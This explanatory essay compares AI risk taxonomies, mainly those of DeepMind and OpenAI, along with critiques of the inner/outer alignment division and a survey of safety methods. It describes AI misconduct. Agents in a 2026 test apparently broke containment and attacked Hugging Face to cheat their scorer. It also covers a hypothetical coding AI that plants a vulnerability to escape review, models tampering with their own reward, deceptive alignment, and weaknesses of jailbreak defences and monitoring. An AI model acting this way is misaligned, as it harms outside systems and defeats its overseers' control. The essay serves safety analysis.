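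### Why DeepMind sets two areas aside

Shah and colleagues develop their approach only for misuse and misalignment. They set mistakes aside because ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, works well when there is no adversary. Such engineering has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, though they admit this is partly because they set a high bar for severe harm. Where people already defend a system against deliberate attacks, those defences should also stop mistakes. Developers are also making AI more capable, which should reduce mistakes without special effort from safety researchers.

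DeepMind names two exceptions, which weaken the case for leaving mistakes out. First, an AI doing original research might develop a harmful technology without realising it. DeepMind's example is "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. If scientists had not already warned about it, an AI might have created it without understanding the danger. Testing is unlikely to reveal a danger that the testers don't understand either. Second, armed forces might use AI where the stakes are extreme, because they fear falling behind their rivals. DeepMind proposes banning AI from such settings, but that is largely a matter for governments.

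The paper sets structural risks aside because each tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that a single developer cannot create. Its examples include AI companions that distract people from real relationships and AI systems that gradually take over political and economic responsibilities. Better alignment techniques would help somewhat, because regulators could then require AI systems to follow rules that are hard to state precisely.

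But the problems in this area each need their own remedy, so the area doesn't meet the scheme's criterion of grouping problems that call for similar mitigations. In practice it works much like a residual branch.

### OpenAI's three categories

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* lists three categories of failure instead of four:

- *Human misuse*: people apply AI in ways that violate laws and democratic values. OpenAI's examples include censorship, surveillance, personalised propaganda and scams.
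- *Misaligned AI*: an AI's behaviour is not in line with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent. It might do something for its user that has unintended negative consequences, influence people to act as they otherwise would not, or undermine human control.
- *Societal disruption*: AI brings rapid change that harms individuals or the world. It might increase inequality and social tension, or help authoritarian regimes to pull ahead of democratic ones.

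OpenAI still listed these three in June 2026, but it gives no criterion for the division. It includes much smaller harms than DeepMind does, with a range that runs from harms to one person up to the "irrecoverable loss of human thriving". OpenAI says an AI can be misaligned if its action has unintended negative consequences, even if it had no way to foresee them, so OpenAI has no separate category for mistakes.

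Five cases show the differences. The size of the harm does not matter here, because Shah and colleagues intend their definitions to apply to harm from AI in general.

| Case | DeepMind | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal gets a chatbot to help attack a hospital's computers | Misuse | Human misuse |
| An AI running a power grid overloads a line, not knowing that it needs maintenance | Mistake | Misaligned AI |
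| A government censors its critics with an AI, and the AI's developer approves | None of the four, as worded | Human misuse |
| Companies hand one decision after another to AI until people have lost control | Structural risk | Societal disruption, though OpenAI's examples don't include it |
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face during a test in July 2026 | Misalignment | Misaligned AI |

DeepMind's scheme is more useful for the power grid case. The operator could prevent a repeat by giving the AI the maintenance records or by having another program check its actions. Neither fix would do much about an AI that deliberately undermines human control, but OpenAI puts both problems in one category.

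OpenAI's scheme handles censorship better than DeepMind's, which has no category for government censorship that the AI's developer approves of. DeepMind defines misuse and misalignment as harm against the developer's intent, and mistakes are also harms that the developer did not intend. The harm is also not structural if one government could end it by stopping. The same gap would appear if the leaders of an AI company used their own system to seize power. A developer could easily make this omission in a plan for its own use, but the omission leaves out some of the people best placed to cause severe harm.

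### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents could exploit flaws in software. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, discovered a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They seem to have done this mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat it. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, and presents the incident as evidence that AI agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed.

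The first accounts could have supported a different label. At the end of July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI did not know it was hacking and was just completing a task. In the ordinary sense of "know", that would make the break-in a mistake. A month later, Wijk and colleagues reported that agents had joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside the scope of their tasks. OpenAI published one agent's reasoning, which described the attack as "arguably unauthorized". The published reasoning shows that some agents recognised this, but it is harder to say how many, because the investigators had to rely on often unreliable AI tools to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts.

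Under DeepMind's wider sense of "know", the break-in would probably count as misalignment on either account. OpenAI found that one of the training runs behind the main model had increasingly rewarded complex cheating, such as searching for hidden files and probing the limits of the tools provided. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the attack. If it did, the reason for the attack was intrinsic, even if no agent had considered whether it was hacking.

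The incident also produced a real example of the problem Filan raised. One agent considered running unauthorised code on Hugging Face's system, recognised that it should not harm real infrastructure, and paused. Another agent then set a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. Obeying such a message may resemble misuse, but it falls outside DeepMind's definition, which requires a user who intends the harm, because the instruction came from another AI.

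### Whether to separate misuse from misalignment

In October 2024, before either developer had published its scheme, Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. In *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (Ngo, 2024), a short talk that drew on his research at OpenAI, he observed that other speakers disagreed about whether there were three or four types of AI risk but all included these two. He argued that the distinction mattered less as AI systems turned from tools into agents. Someone who wants to misuse an agent will tell it to act by itself, and from then on its behaviour may look just like that of a misaligned AI that set out on its own. Only the first step is different, and Ngo doubted that this step was the best basis for dividing up threats.

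He gave three examples of technical work that the two problems share:

- Developers need to monitor users in case they misuse an AI, and to monitor the AI in case it is misaligned. Much of the same infrastructure can do both.
- A *backdoor* is a hidden trigger that makes a model radically change its behaviour. A deceptive AI that behaves well until it sees an opportunity would also change radically in response to certain inputs, so detecting one is technically similar to detecting the other.
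- A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something bad that it would normally refuse to do. A misaligned AI might send another AI a hidden message with the same effect. Defending against either means making the model resist harmful inputs.

Ngo thought the distinction was not very useful for governance either, because so much depends on which actor is involved. People often discuss biological weapons as something terrorists might build with openly available AI, which is an argument for keeping powerful models closed. But state militaries have probably developed most of the worst biological weapons, and they would have powerful AI anyway. Open models might help everyone else defend themselves, so concern about biological weapons could also support keeping models open. The threat from misalignment varies too, since a misaligned AI on a lone server in the Bahamas is very different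 from one that has spread throughout a major military.

He suggested talking instead about a *misaligned coalition*, a group of humans and AIs trying to grab power illegitimately. Examples include terrorist groups and law-breaking corporations. He argued that it would usually not matter whether humans or AIs were in charge, since people could tackle the coalition the same way. He admitted he had no clear classification of such coalitions, except that they range from small actors, which are dangerous if AI is widely available, to large ones, which are dangerous if a few actors control it.

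DeepMind separates misuse from misalignment on the grounds that they need different mitigations. Albanie told Filan that misuse calls for measures aimed at people, such as filtering harmful requests, while misalignment calls for work on the AI's goals and how it learns them. His clearest example was the "know your customer" check, in which a company uses someone's history in the outside world as evidence of their intentions, because an AI has no such history. Filan replied that limiting an AI's access seemed fairly similar. Albanie agreed, but said the evidence for trusting an AI was different.

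Ngo's argument is strongest for defences outside the model. Detailed monitoring can catch a harmful action whether a person or the AI initiated it. Strong security makes it harder for a thief to steal the weights and for an AI to copy itself elsewhere. DeepMind lists repairing vulnerable infrastructure under misuse, but repairing the flaws in Hugging Face's systems would have hindered the agents as much as human hackers. Shah and colleagues themselves recommend treating a misaligned AI like an untrusted employee, and they describe one way of testing defences against it as an extension of their misuse tests. OpenAI's response to the incident included stronger isolation, less internet access and more monitoring, all of which would also have made sense if a person had been directing the agents.

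DeepMind's case is stronger for what happens inside the model. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps protect against malicious users, but it gives much less protection when the model itself is the adversary, because the model may learn to refuse only when there are signs that it is being watched. Judging work that is too difficult for people to check is also mainly an alignment problem, since a company can often recognise a request to build a weapon without help. Preventing misalignment can also conflict with preventing misuse, because a model that does whatever its user wants is better aligned with that user but more dangerous if the user is a criminal. Merging the two branches would make this conflict easy to miss.

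So DeepMind's criterion supports separating misuse from misalignment in training, but gives much less reason to separate them in security and monitoring. A tree that followed the criterion strictly might first separate training the model to behave well from limiting the damage if it doesn't, and then distinguish misuse from misalignment mainly under training. If the first split is instead between misuse and misalignment, one monitoring team may serve both branches, much as one policy team could in Christiano's tree.

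Ngo's substitute has a larger problem as a first division, because it covers only attempts to grab power. It leaves out the biased loan system and the flattering assistant. Even the Hugging Face agents are a doubtful case, because they acted together and broke into systems, but did so to pass a test. His point about actors is easier to keep. Shah and colleagues already ask which kinds of people might misuse a system, and a similar question about where a misaligned AI is running could go under misalignment.

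### Whether AI systems will remain tools

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* that OpenAI's scheme mistakenly treats AI as a "mere tool" that people will go on directing indefinitely. He accepts that this is possible in theory but expects competition to make it almost impossible. Suppose a company has an employee approve every purchase its AI makes, and a rival saves time and money by doing without one. The company then has a reason to stop its own checks. People as a whole can gradually lose control through such decisions without any misuse or misalignment, even if each decision is sensible for the company that makes it and every AI does what its owner wants.

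He criticises each of OpenAI's categories. He thinks that laws written for a world without such AI are a poor standard for misuse. The worry about someone using AI to assemble a new virus, for example, doesn't depend on whether they broke the law. He also objects to separating misuse from ordinary use, since many ordinary uses could have large-scale harmful side effects. OpenAI describes misaligned AI as acting on behalf of its user, although it might act against its user or have no effective user at all. Under societal disruption, OpenAI worries that the wrong people or governments will get ahead, but not that AI systems will outcompete people in general.

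Mowshowitz accepts that the three categories are technically complete. He paraphrases them as a human doing something bad on purpose, an AI doing something bad that the human did not intend, and things turning out badly without anything directly bad happening. The third is a residual branch, and someone who read only OpenAI's examples of it, inequality and social tension, would be unlikely to think of a gradual loss of control. Mowshowitz therefore wants a fourth category, or at least an explicit mention.

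The criticism is a little too strong, because OpenAI's document does discuss AI systems that copy themselves, work together or change their objectives. OpenAI argues that people must still be able to intervene in such systems and deactivate capabilities. Its definition of misaligned AI was also broad enough to cover the Hugging Face agents, even though they were not carrying out any user's wishes. But the ability to intervene does not answer Mowshowitz's main point that people may choose not to, because handing over control is more profitable.

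Shah and colleagues at DeepMind list this problem, a gradual loss of human control, among their structural risks, but they leave all of those risks to future work. Their tree therefore includes the problem but no method for solving it. They also did not discover the problem by dividing up the risks, since their paper cites earlier work on it.

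## Dividing misalignment by where training goes wrong

Christiano distinguishes outer alignment, where misalignment can begin with the choice of training objective, from inner alignment, where it can begin with what the system learns from that objective. More recent schemes use close variants of this division, but critics argue that it makes the problem harder than necessary.

### A wrong reward and a right one

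During training, a program scores what the system does, with either a reward that should be high or a loss that should be low, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to improve the score.

In the video game CoastRunners, boats race round a course and players can also earn points by collecting items. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, describe an AI whose developers rewarded it for its score. The developers wanted it to finish the race, but it learned to drive in small circles, collecting items and crashing into other boats, because this earned more points. It outscored every human player but never finished. This was a failure of outer alignment. The AI had learned exactly what the reward measured, so more training would only have made it better at going in circles. The developers needed a different reward, perhaps one for progress along the course.

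*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives an example where the score is right. Suppose developers want a program to detect cows with as few errors as possible, and they penalise it for each wrong answer during training. If all the cows in the training photographs stand in grassy fields, the program may learn to look for grass and so miss a cow standing on sand. Testing it on more photographs of fields would not reveal the problem, and changing the penalty would not fix it. The developers need photographs of cows in other places.

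The cow detector is a simple case of what people now call an inner alignment failure. The term originally applied only to trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective, and a failure meant that this objective didn't match the loss function. Such a system is more worrying than a bad cow detector because it can pursue the wrong objective competently.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) records a mathematical reading, in which inner misalignment is the gap between the ideal system and the trained one that remains even when the objective is perfect. Let *L(f)* be the average loss of a system *f* in the situations that matter, and compare four systems:

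- *f*₀, the best possible system
- *f*₁, the best system that the chosen type of network can represent
- *f*₂, the network of that type that does best on the training data
- *f*₃, the network that training actually produces

The gap then has three parts:

*L(f₃)* − *L(f₀)* = [*L(f₁)* − *L(f₀)*] + [*L(f₂)* − *L(f₁)*] + [*L(f₃)* − *L(f₂)*]

The errors come from the limits of the network, the data and the training algorithm. The cow detector's errors come mostly from the limits of its data, because looking for grass works well on the examples it has.

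This reading is precise, but an average can hide the failures that matter most. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua compare two self-driving systems that learn by imitating people. One predicts more accurately how people drift within a wide lane, and the other responds better to hazards. The first can have the lower average loss because hazards are so rare in the data. So a small gap in loss does not show that a system is safe.

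### Specification and generalisation

Grey and Segerie divide misalignment into specification failures, where people don't correctly specify what they want, and generalisation failures, where the system learns something else despite a correct specification. They separate the two because the technical solutions tend to differ greatly, as they do for the boat and the cow detector. But they say the two kinds often interact and make each other worse.

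They add a third part, instrumental subgoals, such as avoiding being switched off in order to finish a task. They note that people often count this as a generalisation problem. It fits awkwardly beside the other two parts because the subgoal comes from pursuing any goal at all rather than from a particular fault in training. Even a system with exactly the right goal could have a reason to resist being switched off.

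Training data also has no clear place in this division. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua count both the loss function and the choice of data as part of the *proxy*, the measurable stand-in for what people want. By that standard, the cow detector's developers chose a bad proxy, and the failure looks like a specification failure. Someone who counts only the loss function as the specification would call it a generalisation failure. Two teams could therefore put the same research on better training data under different branches.

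In DeepMind's paper, Shah and colleagues divide the intrinsic reasons for misalignment into two categories. One is incorrect inputs to training, such as bad data or a bad reward. The other is flawed cognition (faulty beliefs or goals) with other causes, such as a network's tendency to learn some patterns more easily than others. This division has a similar difficulty. They write that the categories "may not be clearly separable", and four of their five example scenarios list both.

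In one of these scenarios, developers reward a coding AI for each of its proposed changes that goes into use. The AI learns to get changes accepted instead of writing good code, and takes shortcuts where reviewers are unlikely to notice. Once the developers trust it with more permissions, it slips in a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review. The incorrect input is the reward, which the AI receives even for changes with subtle faults. The flawed cognition is a long-term goal of getting changes accepted, together with a habit of evading oversight. However, the bad reward seems to have helped produce the bad goal, so the two are successive steps in one failure rather than alternative explanations. The biased loan system is the only scenario with flawed cognition alone, and even there, biased records of past loans could have been the cause.

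Shah and colleagues also give a second version of the division. *Specification gaming* happens when a flawed reward or flawed data encourages behaviour that the designers don't want. *Goal misgeneralisation* happens when the system learns an unintended goal that fits the training data but leads to bad behaviour in new situations. The two can also combine. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained language models in settings that rewarded small forms of specification gaming, such as flattery. The models occasionally went on to tamper with their own code to change their reward.

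Shah and colleagues worry most about *deceptive alignment*, in which a system has a long-term goal that it knows people don't share, and deliberately takes power away from them to achieve it. They argue that this requires specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and the ability to plan. They think specification gaming is very common and planning is very likely to emerge as AI improves. They are least sure whether misgeneralisation will produce long-term goals, and rate this anywhere from very unlikely to plausible.

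If all three conditions are necessary, preventing any one of them would be enough to prevent deceptive alignment. For this risk, the two branches, specification and generalisation, are therefore alternatives (an OR split). If the goal is a fully aligned system, both are required (an AND split), because a failure in either can leave the system misaligned.

### Turner's argument against the division

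Alex Turner, who later helped write DeepMind's paper, objects to the inner/outer division itself in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). He criticizes a three-step plan: write an objective that captures what people want very closely, use it as the loss function, and get the system to care only about that objective. He argues that each step adds a needless difficulty or assumption.

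**Developers don't need an objective that is safe to optimise without limit.** Suppose they want an AI to make diamonds. They might score each of its plans by how many diamonds a very intelligent person would expect it to produce. An AI that cares only about this score has a reason to find plans that fool the person, and a more capable AI will find more of them. Turner was 95% confident that any such objective would have loopholes unrelated to what its designers meant to measure. He would prefer to train an AI that cares about diamonds, and so has no reason to look for loopholes in the scoring.

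Turner points out that nobody has written a safe objective even for copying one strawberry and then doing nothing else. If the problem were the complexity of human values, simple goals should have been easier, so he concludes that much of the difficulty comes from the method of writing an objective. That is reasonable, but these failures would also be unsurprising if alignment were hard by every method. Turner accepts that the failures are not evidence that his own approach is easy.

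**A loss function need not describe what people want.** Turner compares it to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue. During training, the loss on each example determines a small change to the network, which strengthens or weakens the computations that led to the behaviour. The network need not acquire the goal of lowering the loss. Similarly, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws. This helps teach the dog to stand, even though the rewarded behaviour isn't what the trainer ultimately wants.

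A researcher would judge a proposal such as "reward the AI when it makes someone smile" differently depending on whether they treat reward as the AI's goal or as a training signal. It is obviously dangerous to have a powerful AI maximise smiles as its goal. If the reward is a training signal, Turner argues that nobody knows enough about how rewards shape values to say whether the AI would come to care about people. He accepts that thinking of reward as the goal works well enough for chess, where a program can check exactly who has won.

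**Making a system care only about the objective is unnatural.** Human brains have reward circuits, but people don't simply try to activate them. A soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends is acting on values that past rewards helped to form, not seeking another reward. Turner also cites a woman who stimulated herself through an electrode in her brain for whole days, neglecting her family and hygiene. He thinks her case suggests what maximising the reward signal itself would look like.

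People are therefore inner alignment failures relative to their own reward circuits, and they are also the only known source of human values. Turner estimates that this is roughly one bit of evidence against the division, enough to move someone from even odds to thinking the division twice as likely to be bad as good. A modest estimate is appropriate because human brains and artificial networks differ in important ways.

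Quintin Pope, whose ideas contributed to the essay, concludes that if good values can come from the right sort of inner alignment failure, researchers should study which failures produce which values. That work has no natural place in a tree with the branch "solve inner alignment", since the goal of that branch is to prevent every such failure. Someone using the tree to find missing research could therefore overlook it.

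Turner's view also casts doubt on adversarial training, one of the methods under inner alignment in Christiano's tree. Suppose an AI already cares about people, and its trainers look for situations where it would leave the laboratory without permission. They find one where it believes someone outside is dying, and they penalise it for going to help. The penalty might weaken its concern for people as well as its tendency to leave. Turner calls this worry mostly theoretical, but it shows how a method could succeed on its own branch while making the whole system less aligned.

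### How far the argument reaches

The argument is strongest against the strict version of the plan. Christiano commented on a draft that the reward need not capture people's wishes exactly. It could track them well enough, in the situations the system can reach, that the system could not predict where it and their wishes would differ. Evan Hubinger, who helped introduce the terms, has also used a looser version that aims for a system with the goal the reward describes.

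Turner illustrates Hubinger's version with an AI that runs through mazes to reach gold coins. A person watches through one-way glass and presses a reward button when the AI seems to touch a coin. The AI could cover the glass with a screen showing a fake video. If training has made it care about gold coins, it has no reason to cover the glass, and the flaw in the reward doesn't matter. Turner disagrees less with this version. Hubinger himself had said that the original terms presumed developers should find an aligned loss function and train a model to optimise it, and had called this their "biggest mistake".

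One reviewer of Turner's essay accepted that loss functions work like chisels but thought this made alignment harder. If the loss doesn't determine a system's goals, developers have even less control over those goals and may find them very hard to predict from the training recipe. Turner says alignment still seems difficult to him, but he claims that one source of difficulty, scoring the plans of a superintelligence that is trying to cheat, disappears. The reviewer argues that an equally serious difficulty may replace it.

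Another commenter argued that rewards must still be reliable during training. The AI might hide a diamond from the people scoring it and miss a reward it should have received, or the trainers might accidentally show it a fake diamond. Such errors would gradually change what it valued. Turner replied that only the rewards the AI actually receives matter, not the highest score that some imaginable plan could get. This narrows the disagreement considerably, because developers would still have to reward the right things in the cases that come up, which is a form of outer alignment, but would not need an objective that withstands every possible trick.

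Turner also said he would become more pessimistic about his approach if, within about a year, it had not led to experimentally confirmed insights that researchers would otherwise have missed. More than a year later, a reader asked him what he now thought.

Another comment defended the division as a way to find faults in a proposal, but not as a way to split the work between teams, because each half needs information from the other. A method that could give a system any objective would have to keep track of everything, even the number of atoms in a rock, because some objective might depend on it. Knowing roughly what people want would make the task far easier. Conversely, someone who writes an objective without knowing how the system represents the world may use a word that the system interprets differently.

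The two-part structure may disappear when an AI reflects on its own training. The division assumes that people run one process, training, which produces another, the system's own planning. If the AI helps design the training, its current motives influence the objective that will shape its later motives. A fault in either the motives or the objective could then cause a fault in the other. Grey and Segerie mention an early step in this direction, in which Google used its AlphaEvolve system to improve the training of the language models on which AlphaEvolve is based. Improving a training process is much less than choosing its objective, but the division becomes less useful as AI takes over more of the design of training.

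### Dividing the problem to suit existing disciplines

Another proposal is to divide alignment into parts that established disciplines know how to tackle, even if each part is harder. Its premise is that alignment researchers don't agree on what the problem is, so it is hard for many people to work on it in parallel. Mathematicians and computer scientists share standards for what counts as a solution, so they can divide up very hard problems and build on each other's results.

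The proposal has two parts. The first is to build a system that can optimise any mathematical function it receives. Let *f* be a formula that gives every string of text a score from 0 to 1. The system must find a string whose expected score is at least as high as that of any string a person or organisation could find, leaving aside scores that depend on cryptographic secrets. For example, if *f* gives 1 to valid proofs of a theorem and 0 to everything else, the system must be at least as good as people at proving that theorem. The second part is to express human values in purely mathematical language. People would then give the system those values as *f* and ask for a plan.

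One safety advantage, according to the proposal, is that the system's plan should score at least as well as doing nothing, because people can write "do nothing". But this protects people only if *f* is right. If *f* leaves out something important, a plan could score higher than "do nothing" and still be a disaster. The proposal therefore keeps the division between outer and inner alignment in a mathematical form, and it needs the kind of objective that Turner considers unnecessary. It also concedes that formalising values may not be much easier than the whole alignment problem.

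A division that triples the work could still let it finish sooner if ten times as many people can contribute. This depends on the new people being able to work on the hardest part, which here may be formalising values, the part with the least settled methods.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua offer a more developed attempt to use an existing discipline, learning theory. They replace the single objective with many specific requirements. Each has its own loss function *ℓ*, its own distribution of examples *D* and a threshold *τ* for the highest acceptable loss. If *T* is the distribution from which the requirements come, the aim is to find a system *h* that makes this probability as small as possible:

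P₍ℓ,D,τ₎∼T [ E₍x∼D₎ *ℓ(h, x)* > *τ* ]

This is the chance that the system fails a randomly chosen requirement. A self-driving car might have one requirement for ordinary driving and another for avoiding collisions in hazardous situations. Once the car meets the requirement for ordinary driving, further improvement there cannot make up for hitting pedestrians.

This formulation lets them prove how much testing is enough. Suppose losses run from 0 to 1, and a developer wants to reject any system that misses more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1. The developer accepts a 5% chance of passing such a system by mistake. By their theorem, it is enough to draw 120 requirements at random, test the system on 35 fresh examples of each, and pass it only if it meets all 120. This works however the developer trained the system, as long as it is fixed before the test.

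The guarantee from learning theory covers only the kinds of requirement in *T*. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that faithfully represent what people want, and they have no general answer to how many requirements a system must train on before it will meet the rest.

### A test for a good division

These disputes suggest three conditions for a good AND split: people can solve the parts separately, the solutions combine to solve the whole, and the parts together are no harder than the whole.

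The last condition is easy to overlook. Suppose a manager needs a letter translated, and divides the job into compiling a dictionary that is correct in every context and training a clerk to follow it and nothing else. Two teams could do these jobs separately and combine their results into a translation, but either job would take far longer than translating the letter. Turner objects to dividing alignment into outer and inner alignment for essentially this reason.

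| Division | Can people solve the parts separately? | Do the solutions combine? | Are the parts harder than the whole? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer and inner alignment, strict version | Only partly, since each needs information from the other | Yes, if the system keeps the objective in new situations | Yes, if Turner is right |
| Specification and generalisation failures | Often, since the remedies differ | Only if developers also deal with interactions | Not necessarily, since neither part demands a perfect objective |
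| Incorrect inputs and flawed cognition | Often not, since one can cause the other | Yes, if developers fix both | Probably not |
| Mathematical optimisation and formal values | Yes | Yes, if the formal values are right | Probably, as the proposal accepts |
| Choosing requirements and generalising across them | Largely | Yes, if the requirements represent what people want | Unknown |

The division into misuse and misalignment satisfies the last condition well, because the goal already requires preventing each kind of harm. It satisfies the condition about combining solutions less well, because of the conflict over how far a model should obey its user.

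A division that fails the test can still be a useful checklist for finding out why a system misbehaved, but it is riskier as a way to assign work. A team responsible only for the coding AI's flawed cognition might train away its habit of hiding bad code, but the reward for accepted changes, which another team handles, could keep bringing the habit back.

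## Placing methods under the branches

Once a tree has divided the problem, its author lists methods under each part. Google DeepMind's safety paper does this in detail for misuse and misalignment. Some of the methods belong under several parts. A list of methods also doesn't show whether they would all fail for the same reason.

### Methods against misuse

DeepMind's strategy is to keep people who would cause severe harm away from a model's dangerous capabilities. Developers first test whether the model has such capabilities, and add protections if it does. Shah and colleagues describe six kinds of protection:

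- *Securing model weights*: Someone who steals the weights can easily remove the model's safeguards with further training. The developer therefore gives access only to staff who need it, for as long as they need it. It can also run the model on hardware that encrypts all data leaving the processor.
- *Safety post-training*: After the main training, developers teach the model to refuse harmful requests by showing it examples of harmless answers. They also search for jailbreaks, train the model to resist them, and search again.
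- *Capability suppression*: Developers try to make the model unable to help with a harmful request. They might remove dangerous material from the training data, or edit the trained model so that it "unlearns" what it knows.
- *Monitoring*: Probes, other language models or human reviewers look for signs of misuse in conversations. If they find any, the developer can end the conversation or pass it to a weaker model.
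- *Access restrictions*: The developer offers the dangerous capabilities only to users whose identity and purpose it has checked. A biologist at a known laboratory might get a version that can discuss pathogens in detail, while the public gets one that can't.
- *Societal readiness*: People use AI to strengthen society's defences, for example by repairing flaws in power companies' software or detecting new epidemics from genetic material in waste water.

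Several of these methods have known weaknesses. Shah and colleagues cite evidence that refusal training mostly changes the first few words of a model's answer, which may make it easy to bypass. Despite over 9,000 papers on making image classifiers resist deliberately misleading inputs, anyone with full access to a classifier can still fool it. Researchers dispute whether any unlearning method really removes knowledge from a model.

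It therefore makes sense to use several protections together, but they are not six interchangeable alternatives. A thief who has the weights can run the model on private computers, where nobody monitors the conversations or vets the user. On the other hand, perfect security for the weights does nothing to stop someone who simply asks the model for help. Shah and colleagues don't label their splits as AND or OR, but their descriptions suggest roughly this tree:

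- Prevent severe harm from misuse (OR)
  - Remove the dangerous capability completely
  - Keep bad actors from using the capability (AND)
    - Prevent theft of the weights
    - Prevent misuse through the developer's own service (OR)
      - Train the model to refuse
      - Monitor conversations
      - Restrict access
  - Prepare society so that attempts to cause harm fail

A developer with good refusals, monitoring and vetting but poor security has three methods on one side of an AND split and none on the other. A plain list of six protections would make this developer look well prepared.

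### Methods against misalignment

DeepMind has two lines of defence against misalignment, each intended to prevent severe harm even if the other fails. The first is meant to produce an aligned model, and the second to limit the damage if the model is misaligned anyway.

The first line begins with *amplified oversight*, which means using AI to help people judge AI outputs, as in Christiano's idea of a better teacher. Suppose an AI writes a contract several thousand pages long. A lawyer would take a very long time to check it all, but a second AI could point out a few suspicious lines for the lawyer to examine.

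Shah and colleagues plan to focus on debate between AI systems, but the evidence they report is mixed. Kenton and colleagues (2024) used a weaker language model as the judge. When the debaters had no information that the judge lacked, debate was not significantly better than asking the judge directly. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate and improved a judge's accuracy by about 4%.

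Debate also has a theoretical difficulty, which is that a dishonest debater might break a false claim into many smaller ones, only one of which is wrong, without either debater knowing which. The honest debater can then only guess where the error is. Researchers do not yet know whether changing the rules of debate can prevent this.

The next part is *guiding model behaviour*, which means using people's judgements to train the model. Careful judgements are expensive to collect, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict them. Developers can also try to learn more from each judgement. Choosing the better of two answers gives at most one bit of information, however long the person thought about it, while a written correction can give much more.

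The last part is *robust training*, which includes adversarial training on unusual situations. Some of these situations are hard to create. For example, a deceptive model might behave well until someone shows it the factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but extremely hard to find. Its developers could not produce those factors for a test, but they might be able to alter the model's internal activity so that it acts as if it had seen them, and then train it to behave well in that state.

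These three parts form an AND split. Good judgements don't help if training doesn't pass them on to the model, and a model that behaves well in familiar situations may still fail in new ones. If each part worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the first line would work only about 73% of the time. Mistaking the parts for alternatives would give an estimate of 99.9%.

In the second line of defence, security measures limit what the AI can reach and record what it does. Monitoring uses systems that need little compute to check the AI's actions, and sends the most suspicious ones to stronger systems or to people, who can investigate or substitute a safer action. Blocking an action is not always safe. For example, if an AI is steering a car towards a wall, something else has to take over the steering.

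Shah and colleagues think the first line could be enough in principle but expect it to have gaps in practice. The two lines form an OR split because severe harm requires both to fail.

### Methods that belong in several places

Monitoring appears under both misuse and misalignment. It also links the two lines of defence against misalignment, because an AI "judge" that checks a model's actions after release is much like one that scores its behaviour during training. Shah and colleagues discuss both uses in one section of their paper.

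Capability suppression can also be used against misalignment. The internet contains many predictions that AI will be hard to align, and a model that learns from them might fulfill them. Developers could remove such text from the training data with the same techniques they use to remove dangerous knowledge, but this might make the model worse at helping with alignment research.

DeepMind lists some research separately as *enablers*, which strengthen other methods but are not enough by themselves. One is *interpretability*, the study of what happens inside a model. Another is *uncertainty estimation*, the attempt to make an AI's stated confidence match how often it is right.

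*Safer design patterns*, the remaining enabler, are choices that make an AI safer but somewhat less useful. Suppose a coding AI writes tests and then code to pass them. If developers reward it for the final result, it may learn to write tests that are easy to cheat. Farquhar and colleagues (2025) instead trained an AI on each step separately, based on whether an overseer thought the step looked sensible. This removed the incentive to write poor tests that would make its later work easier. However, such training may also make an AI worse at long-term planning.

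The table gives examples of how these methods serve different parts of DeepMind's plan. A dash means Shah and colleagues describe no clear use for the method in that part.

| Method | Preventing misuse | Training an aligned model | Limiting harm from a misaligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Finds harmful requests | Similar AI judges score behaviour | Finds harmful actions |
| Capability suppression | Removes dangerous knowledge | Removes text that might encourage misalignment | – |
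| Security | Protects the weights from thieves | – | Limits what the AI can reach |
| Interpretability | Finds signs of misuse in the model's internal activity | Helps people judge outputs | Finds signs of bad behaviour in the model's internal activity |
| Uncertainty estimation | Shows which requests need a closer look | Shows which new situations to train on | Shows which actions need a closer look |
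| Safer design patterns | – | Reduce the reward for cheating | Make the AI explain itself or ask permission |

Someone drawing a tree can deal with such methods in three ways. The simplest is to *duplicate the leaf*, for example by writing "monitoring" under each relevant branch, so that a newcomer can read each branch on its own. But the copies look like separate methods, so a reader may not realise that one fault in a shared monitoring system could weaken every branch that relies on it.

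The author can instead write the method once and *link the leaf* to every branch it serves. DeepMind does something similar in its diagram by drawing the enablers apart from the two lines of defence. Links make it easy to see which branches would be affected if a method failed. But a leaf can then belong to several branches, so the diagram is no longer strictly a tree, and it soon becomes hard to read. The six methods in the table alone would need 15 links.

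The other choice is a *grid of methods against problems*, like the table. A grid has room to explain what a method does for each problem, and an empty column shows that no method addresses that problem. But a grid doesn't show why a problem matters to the root goal, or whether one successful method would be enough. A tree of problems with a grid at the bottom would keep both kinds of information.

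Shah and colleagues use two grids for interpretability. One compares six uses, such as monitoring and finding the cause of a failure, by the properties each requires. The other rates seven techniques, mostly on the same properties. They rate no technique above "medium" for confidence in its results. Medium confidence may be enough to suggest why a model failed, but they say certifying a model as safe would need high confidence. A tree with a single leaf called "interpretability" would not show this gap.

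### When both lines of defence fail

A second line of defence adds much less if it tends to fail together with the first, as with the second stop-sign detector. Nobody knows the real failure rates, but suppose each of two lines fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time.

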